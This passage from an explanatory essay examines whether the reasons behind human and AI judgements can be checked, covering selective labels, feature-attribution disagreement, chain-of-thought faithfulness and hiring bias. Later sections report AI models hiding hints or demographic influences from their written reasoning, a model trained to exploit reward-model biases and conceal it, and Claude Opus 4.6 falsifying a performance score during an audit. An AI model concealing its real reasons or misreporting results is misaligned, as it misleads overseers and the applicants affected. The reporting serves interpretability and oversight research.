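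Kahneman and Klein add that delayed feedback can make people overconfident as well as ignorant. Finance professionals get plenty of feedback on some short-term tasks, which makes them feel competent, but the feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. An analyst may be good at judging whether a company's products will sell but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Most people, including the analyst, cannot tell which judgements the skill covers.

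Employers can get feedback sooner, and on more cases, by using an earlier measure, such as a rating after three months. But that measure may have less to do with how well the person eventually does the job.

### Outcomes seen only for those chosen

If the employer rejects the applicant with 31 points, nobody there will find out how well she would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases receive an outcome, or label. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes an example from a company that made very small loans, which D'Amour advised as a graduate student. When the AI recommended refusing a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no repayment record when the AI recommended approving a loan that an officer had refused.

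The resulting uncertainty can be large. D'Amour derives the width of the range within which the difference between the officers' and the AI's performance must lie:

$$U-L=(1+\ell)\,\Pr(\text{officer refuses, AI approves})$$

Here $U$ and $L$ are the highest and lowest possible values of the difference, and $\ell$ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of approving a bad one. Suppose the two mistakes cost the same and, out of every 1,000 applicants, officers refused 100 whom the AI would have approved. On these cases, the AI makes 100 more mistakes than the officers if all 100 applicants would have defaulted, and 100 fewer if all would have repaid. The range is therefore 200 mistakes per 1,000 applications, and more years of records would not narrow it.

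Missing outcomes can also hide a cue that works. Suppose an employer hires only the top tenth of applicants on the cue with the correlation of 0.2. The people hired are much alike on that cue, so its correlation with performance among them falls to about 0.08. Detecting it would take about 1,100 hires instead of 194, and the employer could easily conclude that the best reason in its selection process doesn't matter.

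Lenders face the same difficulty with whole models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports research showing that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair they are for everyone who applies. Researchers are still working out how much they can infer about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness from such partial records, a question that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes up.

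In strategy and investment, failures also disappear from the records. Hogarth and colleagues mention journalists who study only successful businesses to learn what makes a business succeed, and fund companies that close their worst funds, which makes the average past return of the remaining funds higher than what investors actually earned. If bold expansion makes a few firms rich and bankrupts the rest, someone who studies only the surviving firms will conclude that bold expansion makes firms rich. Managers can also create gaps in the evidence by abandoning a new process after early bad results, because they never learn whether it would have improved.

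A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information, as D'Amour explains in discussing a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender gives AI advice to a random half of its officers, and each half handles 1,000 similar applications. The officers without advice approve 600 loans, of which 60 default, while those with advice approve 650, of which 60 also default. So the advised officers approved 50 more good borrowers with no more defaults. The lender learns this without knowing how many good borrowers either half refused. The method assumes that whether someone repays doesn't depend on how the officer reached the decision. It also tests the advice as a whole, so the lender still wouldn't know which of the AI's reasons, if any, were sound.

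### Proxies and expert labels that may be wrong

Even for people who are chosen, someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Medical schools struggle to define a good doctor, a difficulty that selection researchers call the criterion problem. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a discussion of machine learning in medical selection, says that finding a suitable outcome to train on is perhaps the greatest challenge in the field, and notes that earlier work often settled for supervisors' ratings.

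A noisy proxy makes every reason harder to check. Suppose supervisors' ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with true performance. A cue that correlates at 0.2 with true performance will then correlate at only 0.14 with the ratings, and the number of hires needed to detect it doubles to about 400. This assumes that the supervisors' errors are unrelated to the cue. If supervisors favour people from their own university, a larger sample will not remove the bias and will only make the link between that university and good performance look more certain.

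Many AI developers use experts' opinions as ground truth. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers considered five AI tools. The tools had impressive accuracy scores, which measured how often they agreed with labels from qualified experts, but all five disappointed when the hospital tried them. One tool for outlining brain tumours included "half the scalp", according to one manager.

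When the managers tried to explain the disappointing results, they came to doubt the labels as well as the tools. Radiologists who estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray use different reference atlases, and they disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. The hospital's trials had the same weakness, because the managers scored the tools against the opinions of their own radiologists, and in the brain tumour case against those of a single senior specialist. Some of the results may therefore reflect disagreement between two groups of experts, although that can hardly explain the scalp result.

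*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), by the same researchers, extends the argument to human resources and strategic investing. It reports that the popular ground truth for hiring tools is whether a candidate passed all the interviews, but an employer might care more about several years of good work. A tool trained on interview results could predict interviewers' decisions very accurately and give faithful reasons for its predictions. A recruiter who learned those reasons would get better at predicting whom colleagues will approve, but may not get better at predicting who will do good work.

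A breast cancer tool in the article shows how this can produce misleading evidence that AI outperforms human experts. Its designers asked a panel of radiologists to judge each case from a single mammogram, and used those judgements as the correct answers. The tool then outperformed every expert it was tested against. In practice, radiologists compare several images taken over time, consider the patient's history and, where possible, check their diagnosis against a biopsy, so none of these experts would normally diagnose cancer from a single mammogram.

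In strategy, people may disagree about whether a decision succeeded even when they know all the facts. One director may call an expansion a success because it doubled market share, while another calls it a failure because it never made a profit. Until they agree on what counts as success, no record can show whether the reasons for expanding were good.

### A world that changes

A reason that held for past cases can also fail for new ones. In an example from Hogarth and colleagues, the local university lowers its admission standards, so the strongest graduates no longer apply for the job, but the personnel manager still relies on what she learned from past applicants. Kahneman and Klein therefore require, among other things, a low risk that conditions will change before an algorithm replaces judgement.

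People can change an outcome by acting on a prediction about it. Hogarth and colleagues describe an employer who gives excellent mentors to the applicants with high test scores. Those applicants then perform well, partly because of the mentors, so the test looks better than it is. The same can happen in strategy when a company puts its best people on the project with the best forecast.

Acting on a prediction can make a bad reason look good in hiring records, but in financial markets it tends to make the prediction fail. If investors learned that shares reliably rise a week after a certain kind of announcement, they would buy on the day, and the later gain would vanish. A reason supported by past market data may therefore have stopped being good once people found it. The 31-year test is even less useful here, because a rule that many investors know about may not last that long.

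### Checking a prediction and checking a reason

The physician Lewis Thomas told of a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid fever before other symptoms appeared. The doctor believed he could detect it from the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue before giving his opinion. His forecasts were always right because he did not wash his hands and was giving his patients typhoid. Hogarth and colleagues use the story to illustrate a wicked environment. A colleague who checked only the doctor's predictions would have found them all correct and copied his method.

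To check a prediction, one compares it with the outcome. To check a reason, one has to find out whether the outcome would have been different if the stated factor had been different, and a record of past cases often can't settle this. Suppose that the employer in the example of the military network engineer has rated 61 earlier hires:

| | Knew cloud software | Did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian career | 24 of 40 rated well | 1 of 1 rated well |
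| Military career | 1 of 1 rated well | 6 of 19 rated well |

Of the 20 people with military careers, 7 did well, as did 7 of the 20 people without cloud software. The two reasons fit the record equally well, and a model could use either and make almost the same predictions. But they lead to different decisions. If the software matters, the employer could hire the engineer and send her on a course, which won't help if the reason is her military career. Only two of the 61 cases separate the two explanations, which is far too few to tell which is right. In general, if two cues have a correlation of 0.9 and only one of them matters, with the same strength as the cue in the earlier calculation, showing that it matters in its own right takes about 1,000 hires instead of 194.

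Developers who care only about prediction can ignore this problem, because an input can help predict an outcome without causing it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widespread view that they should therefore give an algorithm all the data they have. But a feature attribution for such a model can list inputs that are important for prediction but would be useless, or harmful, as advice. The list may also be unstable. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem* that small changes to a model can drastically alter the explanation without changing the model's outputs.

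His colleague Rayid Ghani adds in the same article that people who can't verify a forecast themselves can't easily tell whether its explanation is right either. He still thinks explanations can help people notice that something is wrong. If a hospital model relied heavily on the day of the week when patients arrived, staff would have good reason to be suspicious, but they would need to investigate because the fault might lie in the model or in how the hospital treats people at weekends.

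### A matter of degree

Some learning is still possible in these fields. Hogarth and colleagues say that environments can be more or less kind, and Kahneman and Klein point out that poker rewards skill even though it is full of chance. They also give personal lending as an example of a task that organisations should hand to algorithms. Each default is hard to predict, but lenders have many similar cases and a measurable outcome. In Kahneman and Klein's view, using algorithms has made loan decisions faster, cheaper and fairer.

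Large employers can come close to this for some jobs. A company that hires 5,000 call-centre workers a year and records how long each one stays could detect a correlation of about 0.04 from one year's hires, once enough time had passed to see who left. It could test dozens of reasons against a strict threshold, then retest them the following year to see which still held. Needing 194 hires is hardly an obstacle for such a company, but it is a serious one for a firm that appoints three regional managers a year.

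Share prices change by the second, which gives investors even more data points, but these barely help them tell whether a rule makes money. Measuring the same 16 years daily instead of yearly gives a better estimate of how much the rule's returns vary, but almost no better estimate of their average. Investors still have to wait for more years of returns, or rely on past periods that other people have already searched for patterns.

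Size also does little to correct systematic errors. A lender with a million loans still has no repayment record for the people it refused, and a large employer's ratings may all reflect the same prejudice. A lender can reduce the first problem by approving a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse, and accepting some losses to learn who repays. An employer could similarly interview or hire a few low-scoring applicants at random. This is much harder with strategy, because few companies make the same large decision often enough to leave some of the choices to chance.

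## Are the reasons an AI gives the ones that drove its judgement?

An employer with too few hires to test a reason against results can still ask whether the reason affected the score. If the recruiter's screen gives missing cloud software as the reason for the military engineer's 31 points, the recruiter would at least want to know that this lowered the engineer's score, whether or not cloud software matters for the job. Some people doubt that a system trained on examples can give an accurate account of what affected its scores, and think that demanding one does harm.

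### The case against demanding reasons

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Limits to Legibility* (2022) that AlphaGo could reveal part of its reasoning, but not the most important part. When asked to justify a move, its developers can show the board positions that the search examined, but not why the network rated them as it did. The ratings depend on a huge number of past games, and nobody can trace the rating of one position back to particular games.

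A programmer could easily disguise this gap by making the program show only a few continuations that agree with the network's rating. A spectator might find them convincing and still have only a superficial idea of why the network rated the position that way. Screening software could do the same with past cases. For almost any applicant, it could probably find three similar people who failed and three who succeeded among 5,000 former employees.

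Kulveit thinks people often work similarly, with one mental process reaching the conclusion and another justifying it. If a person keeps their conclusion after someone refutes the justification, the conclusion never depended on that justification. The conclusion may still be right, because the process that reached it may have learned a lot from experience.

He accepts that society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, but expects a strong norm of giving reasons to backfire. Such a norm encourages people to invent respectable arguments for conclusions they reached in some other way, and it can make a good judge worse. A Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would be a much weaker player, and AlphaGo would also get worse if it used far more of its computing power on search and less on its neural network. A listener who refutes a weak justification may discard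 a good judgement along with it.

In Kulveit's example, someone feels that a certain person won't benefit from a personal productivity system. When pressed for a reason, they cite a Twitter thread about research that failed to replicate, then back down when told that the studies are weak. A better answer would be that the feeling comes from experience with about a hundred people met on courses, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time. Kulveit recommends reporting what a judgement was trained on and how often it has been right, and using the judgement if it does better than explicit reasoning.

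### Where the argument is weak

Kulveit argues from analogy and personal experience and offers no experiment. The Go master in his example gets worse because he *chooses* moves by how well he can justify them. A recruiter who scores an applicant first and writes the reasons afterwards avoids most of this harm, though knowing a manager will read the reasons may still push the recruiter towards safe choices.

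The proposed remedy also depends on a track record, and "right more than half the time" means little without the base rate. If 70 per cent of people get nothing from a productivity system, predicting failure for everybody would be right 70 per cent of the time. Even where guessing would be right half the time, a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time needs about 194 recorded judgements to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the 5 per cent significance level, that they beat guessing. A Go program can play that many games quickly, but a recruiter may need years to learn how 194 applicants turned out. The remedy therefore works best in fields like Go, where people can also check the reasons most easily.

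A model with a good average record can also have a serious fault. The hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk might have looked accurate overall, and its developers could see the danger only by knowing which inputs it used. This is a good argument for demanding reasons, but only if the reasons given are the ones that drove the model's judgement.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, make the same point about people affected by a decision. A rejected applicant may want an explanation in order to trust the decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation helps with none of these. Someone who gives bad explanations eventually loses the trust of a person they deal with for years, but an applicant usually gets one explanation and never deals with the employer again,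 so the employer loses little by giving a bad one.

### Several correct explanations of one score

Feature attributions look more objective than a person's account, because software calculates them from the model itself. But the calculation depends on what the software compares. Suppose the screening model were only this formula:

$$\text{score}=47-0.8\,y+3.5\,s$$

Here $y$ is the number of years since the applicant last worked for a private company and $s$ is the number of cloud tools on the résumé. The engineer has 20 years and no tools, so she scores 31. The average applicant has 5 years and two tools, and scores 50. Three reasonable calculations give these results:

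| What the calculation asks | Years away from private companies | Cloud tools |
|---|---|---|
| Why does she score below the average applicant? | −12 | −7 |
| Why does she score below the average military applicant, who has 18 years away and three tools? | −1.6 | −10.5 |
| How would one more year or one more tool change her score? | −0.8 | +3.5 |

SHAP, which divides a score among its inputs, gives the first or second row, depending on the comparison group. LIME, another common method, examines how the model behaves close to the individual case, roughly as the third row does. All the numbers in the table are correct, but the main reason for the low score is her career in the first row and her lack of cloud tools in the other two. Units also affect the explanation. Measuring her career in decades would change the −0.8 in the last row to −8 and make her career look more important.

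Explanation methods also disagree about real models. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction about a person's income, made by a model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first input, while DiCE gave the largest share to the ninth. The researchers also examined counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

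Two equally accurate models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. In the earlier hiring example, most of the employer's 61 past hires either had a civilian career and knew cloud software or had a military career and didn't. One model predicts that people with civilian careers will do well and people with military careers won't. Another predicts success only for people who know cloud software. Each is right about 38 of the 61 people, and they agree on 59. Both reject the engineer, but any sensible attribution method will trace the rejection to her career in the first model and to her software skills in the second. Each explanation describes its model accurately, but the employer may have had no good reason to choose one model over the other.

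Bordt and colleagues found this on medical data too. They trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes prediction task. The two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but even then SHAP could give quite different reasons for each model's prediction about the same person. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

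An attribution can also look sensible when the model has learned nothing. In one study, a classifier trained on real breast cancer data reached 96 per cent accuracy. Its SHAP charts were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Jessica, who writes for a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, describes a 2023 talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors, explained why better mathematics may not solve this. SHAP provably recovers each input's contribution when a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, but these simple models need explaining least. When inputs interact, a complete account also needs terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible groups, which SHAP summarises in 30 numbers.

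Attributions can still be useful. The methods measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong, and an engineer looking for faults may welcome several views of the same model. An employer could also commit to a method, settings and comparison group before seeing any applicants. That would stop anyone from choosing the most convenient explanation later, although someone would still have to defend those choices.

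### Explanations from an interested party

The freedom to choose becomes a bigger problem when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. Bordt and colleagues call such situations adversarial and give job and loan applications as examples. If the engineer suspects discrimination against veterans, the employer can compare her only with other military applicants and report that her lack of cloud tools lowered her score by 10.5 points. The number is correct, but it doesn't show how much her military career lowered her score compared with everyone else's.

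An employer can influence the explanation by choosing the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself. An outside examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, but cannot show that it is more correct than another, because there is no ground truth for explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly. In the engineer's case, an examiner could replace the military employers on her résumé with private ones and see whether the score rises.

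The researchers add that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion would have to forbid black boxes and require readable or otherwise constrained models. Even a readable model does not settle which reason was the "main" one, since the formula above produced different answers. But the engineer could see the whole formula and work out how a cloud course would change her score.

### What written reasoning leaves out

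Language models can write out their reasons before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text piece by piece, and everything already written becomes input for the next piece, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the network also does a great deal of calculation that never appears in the text, and the answer may come mainly from that.

One way to test this is to alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by, for example, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing the text. If a model gives the same answer despite a serious mistake in its reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't determine the answer. The written reasoning strongly affected the answers in some tasks and had little effect in others. On most of the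 tasks, it had less effect in larger and more capable models, possibly because they could solve more of the problems without writing out the steps.

Researchers also put a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with models trained to reason at length before answering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the rate at which these models mentioned a hint they had relied on was often below 20 per cent.

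Results vary with the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but the test used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and its reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Leaving out a helpful hint may do little damage in a logic puzzle, but in hiring, nobody knows in advance whether an enthusiastic note from a previous interviewer is helpful or harmful, so a recruiter needs to know if it influenced the AI's judgement.

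Planted hints are artificial and might exaggerate the problem, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard test questions without hints. In a hiring version, a researcher might ask a model whether Anna is a stronger candidate than Ben and then, in a separate session, whether Ben is stronger than Anna. If the model answers yes both times, citing experience for Anna and education for Ben, its reasons can't both come from one consistent comparison. In the study, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

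### Bias missing from the written reasons

Karvonen and Marks tested the written reasons that models give for hiring decisions. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real IT résumés to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate. They also warned the models against discrimination, using four wordings. With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details about an employer such as Meta, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

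Those gaps appeared when the models answered only yes or no. They disappeared when the researchers asked for brief reasoning first, but returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. This complicates Kulveit's argument, because asking for reasons changed the judgement and, at least in one setting, made it fairer. But the reasons did not reveal the bias when it returned. The researchers searched the biased models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender.

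They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal flipped the model's decision, but the model never acknowledged the signal in its reasoning about them.

The reasons the model gave may still have been true. Suppose every applicant who scores at least 50 gets an interview, and the same résumé scores 48 under one name and 52 under another. A dated format and a lack of private-sector experience may really have kept the score close to the cutoff. The written rationale would then explain most of the score accurately but omit the four-point difference due to the name, which decided the outcome and matters most to an employer worried about discrimination.

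Removing the names might not solve the problem. The researchers anonymised résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank greatly when the researchers neutralised the models' internal pattern for race, which they had extracted from unrelated texts. Race therefore probably explained an important part of the gap.

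Karvonen and Marks suspect that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs the steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé rarely requires such steps, and plausible reasons for rejecting someone are easy to find. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* finds that a task's difficulty affects how much the reasoning drives the answer. It tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and seeing how the model continues.

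An investor could try the same with a model's written analysis of a company. If the analysis assumes sales will grow by 8 per cent a year, the investor could change this to 2 per cent and let the model continue from there. If the model still recommends buying at the same price, the growth forecast probably had little effect on the recommendation.

### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers with access to a network can also look for influences that never appear in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method for listing words that a Claude model is disposed to use, even if it doesn't write them.

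At each of its layers, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how small changes to the list at one layer would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the final layer and position $t'$. Multiplying the current list by $J_\ell$ translates it into the form used at the final layer. The model's ordinary output step then gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and the researchers read off the highest-scoring words. Averaging over many texts picks out words that the activity generally makes more likely, rather than words that fit one particular passage.

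In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but the lens shows "spider" partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the pattern was part of how it reached its answer. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

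The lens can also reveal influences that a model conceals. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit an automated scoring system's biases and hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 on all three kinds of prompt tested, including neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared there for a comparison model without that training. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during a pre-release audit, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures.

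But the words the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Well-practised skills can evidently bypass the part of the network that the lens shows. A candidate's name might affect a hiring score in the same automatic way, and that effect would not show up in the lens.

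The readout is also only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how concepts fit together and handles ideas without a one-word name badly, and that some readouts make no sense to them. If the lens showed "military", "dated" and "reject" for the engineer's résumé, the recruiter still wouldn't know whether her military career had led to the rejection. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the method is enough to monitor a model. In a collection of expert responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda says he expects the method to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives.

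Karvonen and Marks instead started with a suspected influence, such as race, and measured how decisions changed when they neutralised it. This gives much better evidence about that influence than the lens does, but none about influences nobody thought to test. An auditor could use the lens to find possible influences and then test them one by one. Both methods require access to the network's internal activity. A recruiter using a vendor's closed system doesn't have that access, but can still vary the résumé and compare the scores.

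### Human reasons for choices nobody made

People also give reasons that cannot have driven their choices. In their part of the commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mention experiments on choice blindness. In a typical version, someone looks at photographs of two faces and picks the one they find more attractive. The experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Many people don't notice the switch and explain what they like about the face they rejected.

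Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When it clearly preferred one option, they wrote the opening of its next answer so that it picked the other. In 88 per cent of cases, the model then argued for the option it had previously rejected. The lens showed the word "BUT" immediately after the planted choice, although the model almost never voiced an objection. In control cases, which included factual errors such as a wrong capital city, it argued for the planted answer only 3 per cent of the time.

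Whether to interview a borderline applicant is much more like the question about animal welfare than the one about capital cities, so an employer should expect that a language model could write a reasonable case for either decision. A persuasive case for rejecting the engineer is therefore weak evidence that the model rejected her for those reasons.

Dehaene and Naccache think people have some insight into their own thinking, but mostly into slow, step-by-step reasoning. They suggest language models may have a similar limit, citing earlier work in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with its actual calculation. If they are right, a recruiter's account of checking for a required certificate deserves more trust than the same recruiter's account of why an applicant "felt strong". Their view is also a reason to check the cues that experts report, as the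 researchers who studied neonatal nurses did.

An employer can test a recruiter's account of their reasons without waiting for anyone's job performance. Suppose a recruiter insists that an applicant's university hardly matters. The employer could ask them to score 100 invented résumés, half of them from a prestigious university, with skills and experience varied independently. If scores within each half have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

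$$15\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}}=3\text{ points}$$

A 12-point gap in favour of the prestigious university would be four times the standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The recruiter may have been sincere, but their account of their own judgement would be wrong.

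## Do people decide better when the AI explains itself?

A recruiter deciding about one applicant may not care whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones, as long as they help her tell good advice from bad. Suppose an expert and an AI judge the same 100 cases separately, answering yes or no each time, and someone later finds out the right answers:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 55 | 15 |
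| Expert wrong | 20 | 10 |

The expert alone gets 70 cases right and the AI alone gets 75. They disagree on 35 cases, and if the expert never changes an answer that the AI shares, the AI's advice matters only in those 35. If she always follows the AI, she gets 75 right. If she instead follows it in 90 per cent of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and in 40 per cent of the 15 where only she is right, she gets 18 of the 20 and 9 of the 15. With the 55 that both get right, her total is 82, which is complementary performance because it is higher than either gets alone.

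If she accepts a share $h$ of the correct dissents and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, her score is

$$55+20h+15(1-f)$$

An expert who can't tell the AI's correct dissents from its wrong ones accepts both at the same rate. Her score is then $70+5h$, which is at most 75, the score she would get by copying the AI. If an explanation persuaded her to accept 80 per cent of all dissents instead of 50 per cent, her score would rise from 72.5 to 74. An experiment would record a real improvement, even though she would have done better by copying the AI. To beat the AI, she needs $h>0.25+0.75f$. For example, if she accepts 40 per cent of the wrong dissents, she must accept more than 55 per cent of the correct ones.

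### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice only if it lets them verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, because people can check whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and need to solve the maze themselves only if it doesn't. Without the path, they would have to solve the maze or trust the AI.

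Even a poor AI can help if people can check its answers this easily. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels 80 per cent of images correctly, working with an AI that labels only 10 per cent correctly but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Out of every 100 images, the person accepts the AI's 10 correct answers and labels 80 per cent of the other 90 correctly, for a total of 82 instead of 80.

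In another of their examples, by contrast, the AI has to decide whether a film review is positive. The reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The praise does count in favour of the label, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to discover that the label is wrong. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm. Both explanations are highlights, so the form of an explanation doesn't by itself determine whether people can check the answer.

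Many business decisions resemble a harder version of the maze, in which the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing only this path would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. Similarly, a good case for hiring one of 200 applicants doesn't show that she is better than the rest.

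Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification and the team didn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, including mazes and trivia questions, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team outperformed both without a verifiable explanation, but the AI's recommendation and stated confidence may have been enough for that. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already public. The evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know the results had classified them.

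An explanation can also help by exposing a fault, even if it doesn't verify the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to ignore it. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to be rare, because an AI often makes mistakes for credible reasons. The AI may also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who rejects its answer still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

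The theory is hardest to apply to predictions about people. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI recommends approving both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. No explanation could have let the lender verify the first recommendation and reject the second. Fok and Weld therefore suggest judging reliance on the AI by whether it was *expected* to do better than the person, regardless of the outcome. This is fairer to the lender, but it requires a track record, which a company that makes few similar decisions doesn't have.

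Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree. This is realistic, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because whenever an explanation helps, someone can say it must have made checking a little easier. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring how quickly and accurately people check an answer before testing whether the explanation improves decisions. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, design guidance based on Fok and Weld's work, recommends that developers test such explanations with their users because measures against over-reliance can backfire.

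### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with an imaginary reasoner who has no human limits. She knows how often each combination of inputs, prediction and outcome occurs, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If she sees information $V$ before deciding, her expected score is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

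where $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking action $a$ when the truth turns out to be $s$. Call the inputs $X$, the AI's prediction $\hat Y$, and the explanation $Z$. If software computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, then

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

so the explanation is worth nothing to her. She could have computed it herself, and therefore seeing it can't change what she believes. If $X$ includes everything the model used, the prediction adds nothing either.

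The simple screening formula from the hiring example shows why. Someone who knows the formula and the engineer's résumé can work out her score and how many points each input contributed. Software that prints these numbers saves some arithmetic but gives no new evidence about the engineer.

Such an explanation can therefore help only when people can't process all the relevant information or haven't seen all of it. A recruiter with 200 résumés may overlook a line that the explanation highlights. The model may also have used a test result the recruiter never received, in which case both the score and the explanation could give her new information.

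Guo and colleagues suggest measuring three things. The first is how much better an ideal reasoner does with the inputs than with the base rate alone. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much. The second is how much of that possible gain people already achieve without help. The third is how much they gain when they see the explanation. An employer could estimate the first two before paying anyone to design explanations.

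They also argue that an explanation can be useful without verifying the AI's answer. For example, a warning that the AI has seen few similar cases doesn't verify its answer, but it could prompt an expert to rely more on her own knowledge. If she did so mainly when the AI was wrong, the team would make better decisions.

The equation is a theorem, so the only open question is how well it fits real decisions. The ideal reasoner already knows how résumés relate to job performance, but a recruiter may never have had enough cases to learn this. An explanation that draws attention to cloud software could teach the recruiter something the model learned from thousands of earlier employees. Guo and colleagues can count this as overcoming a human limit, but the term would then cover almost everything an expert might hope to learn from a machine.

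The theorem also applies only to explanations computed from the inputs and the prediction. If a language model looks up an applicant's professional licence and finds that it has expired, its rationale contains new evidence, so the theorem does not cover it. Finally, estimating what the ideal reasoner could achieve requires many cases with known outcomes, and in strategy there may be only a handful.

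### What the experiments find on average

Many earlier experiments used an AI that was much better than the participants, so people could improve just by following it more often. Bansal and colleagues (2021) instead gave participants an AI whose accuracy was closer to their own. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of books or beers were positive or negative. On the book reviews, people alone were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent.

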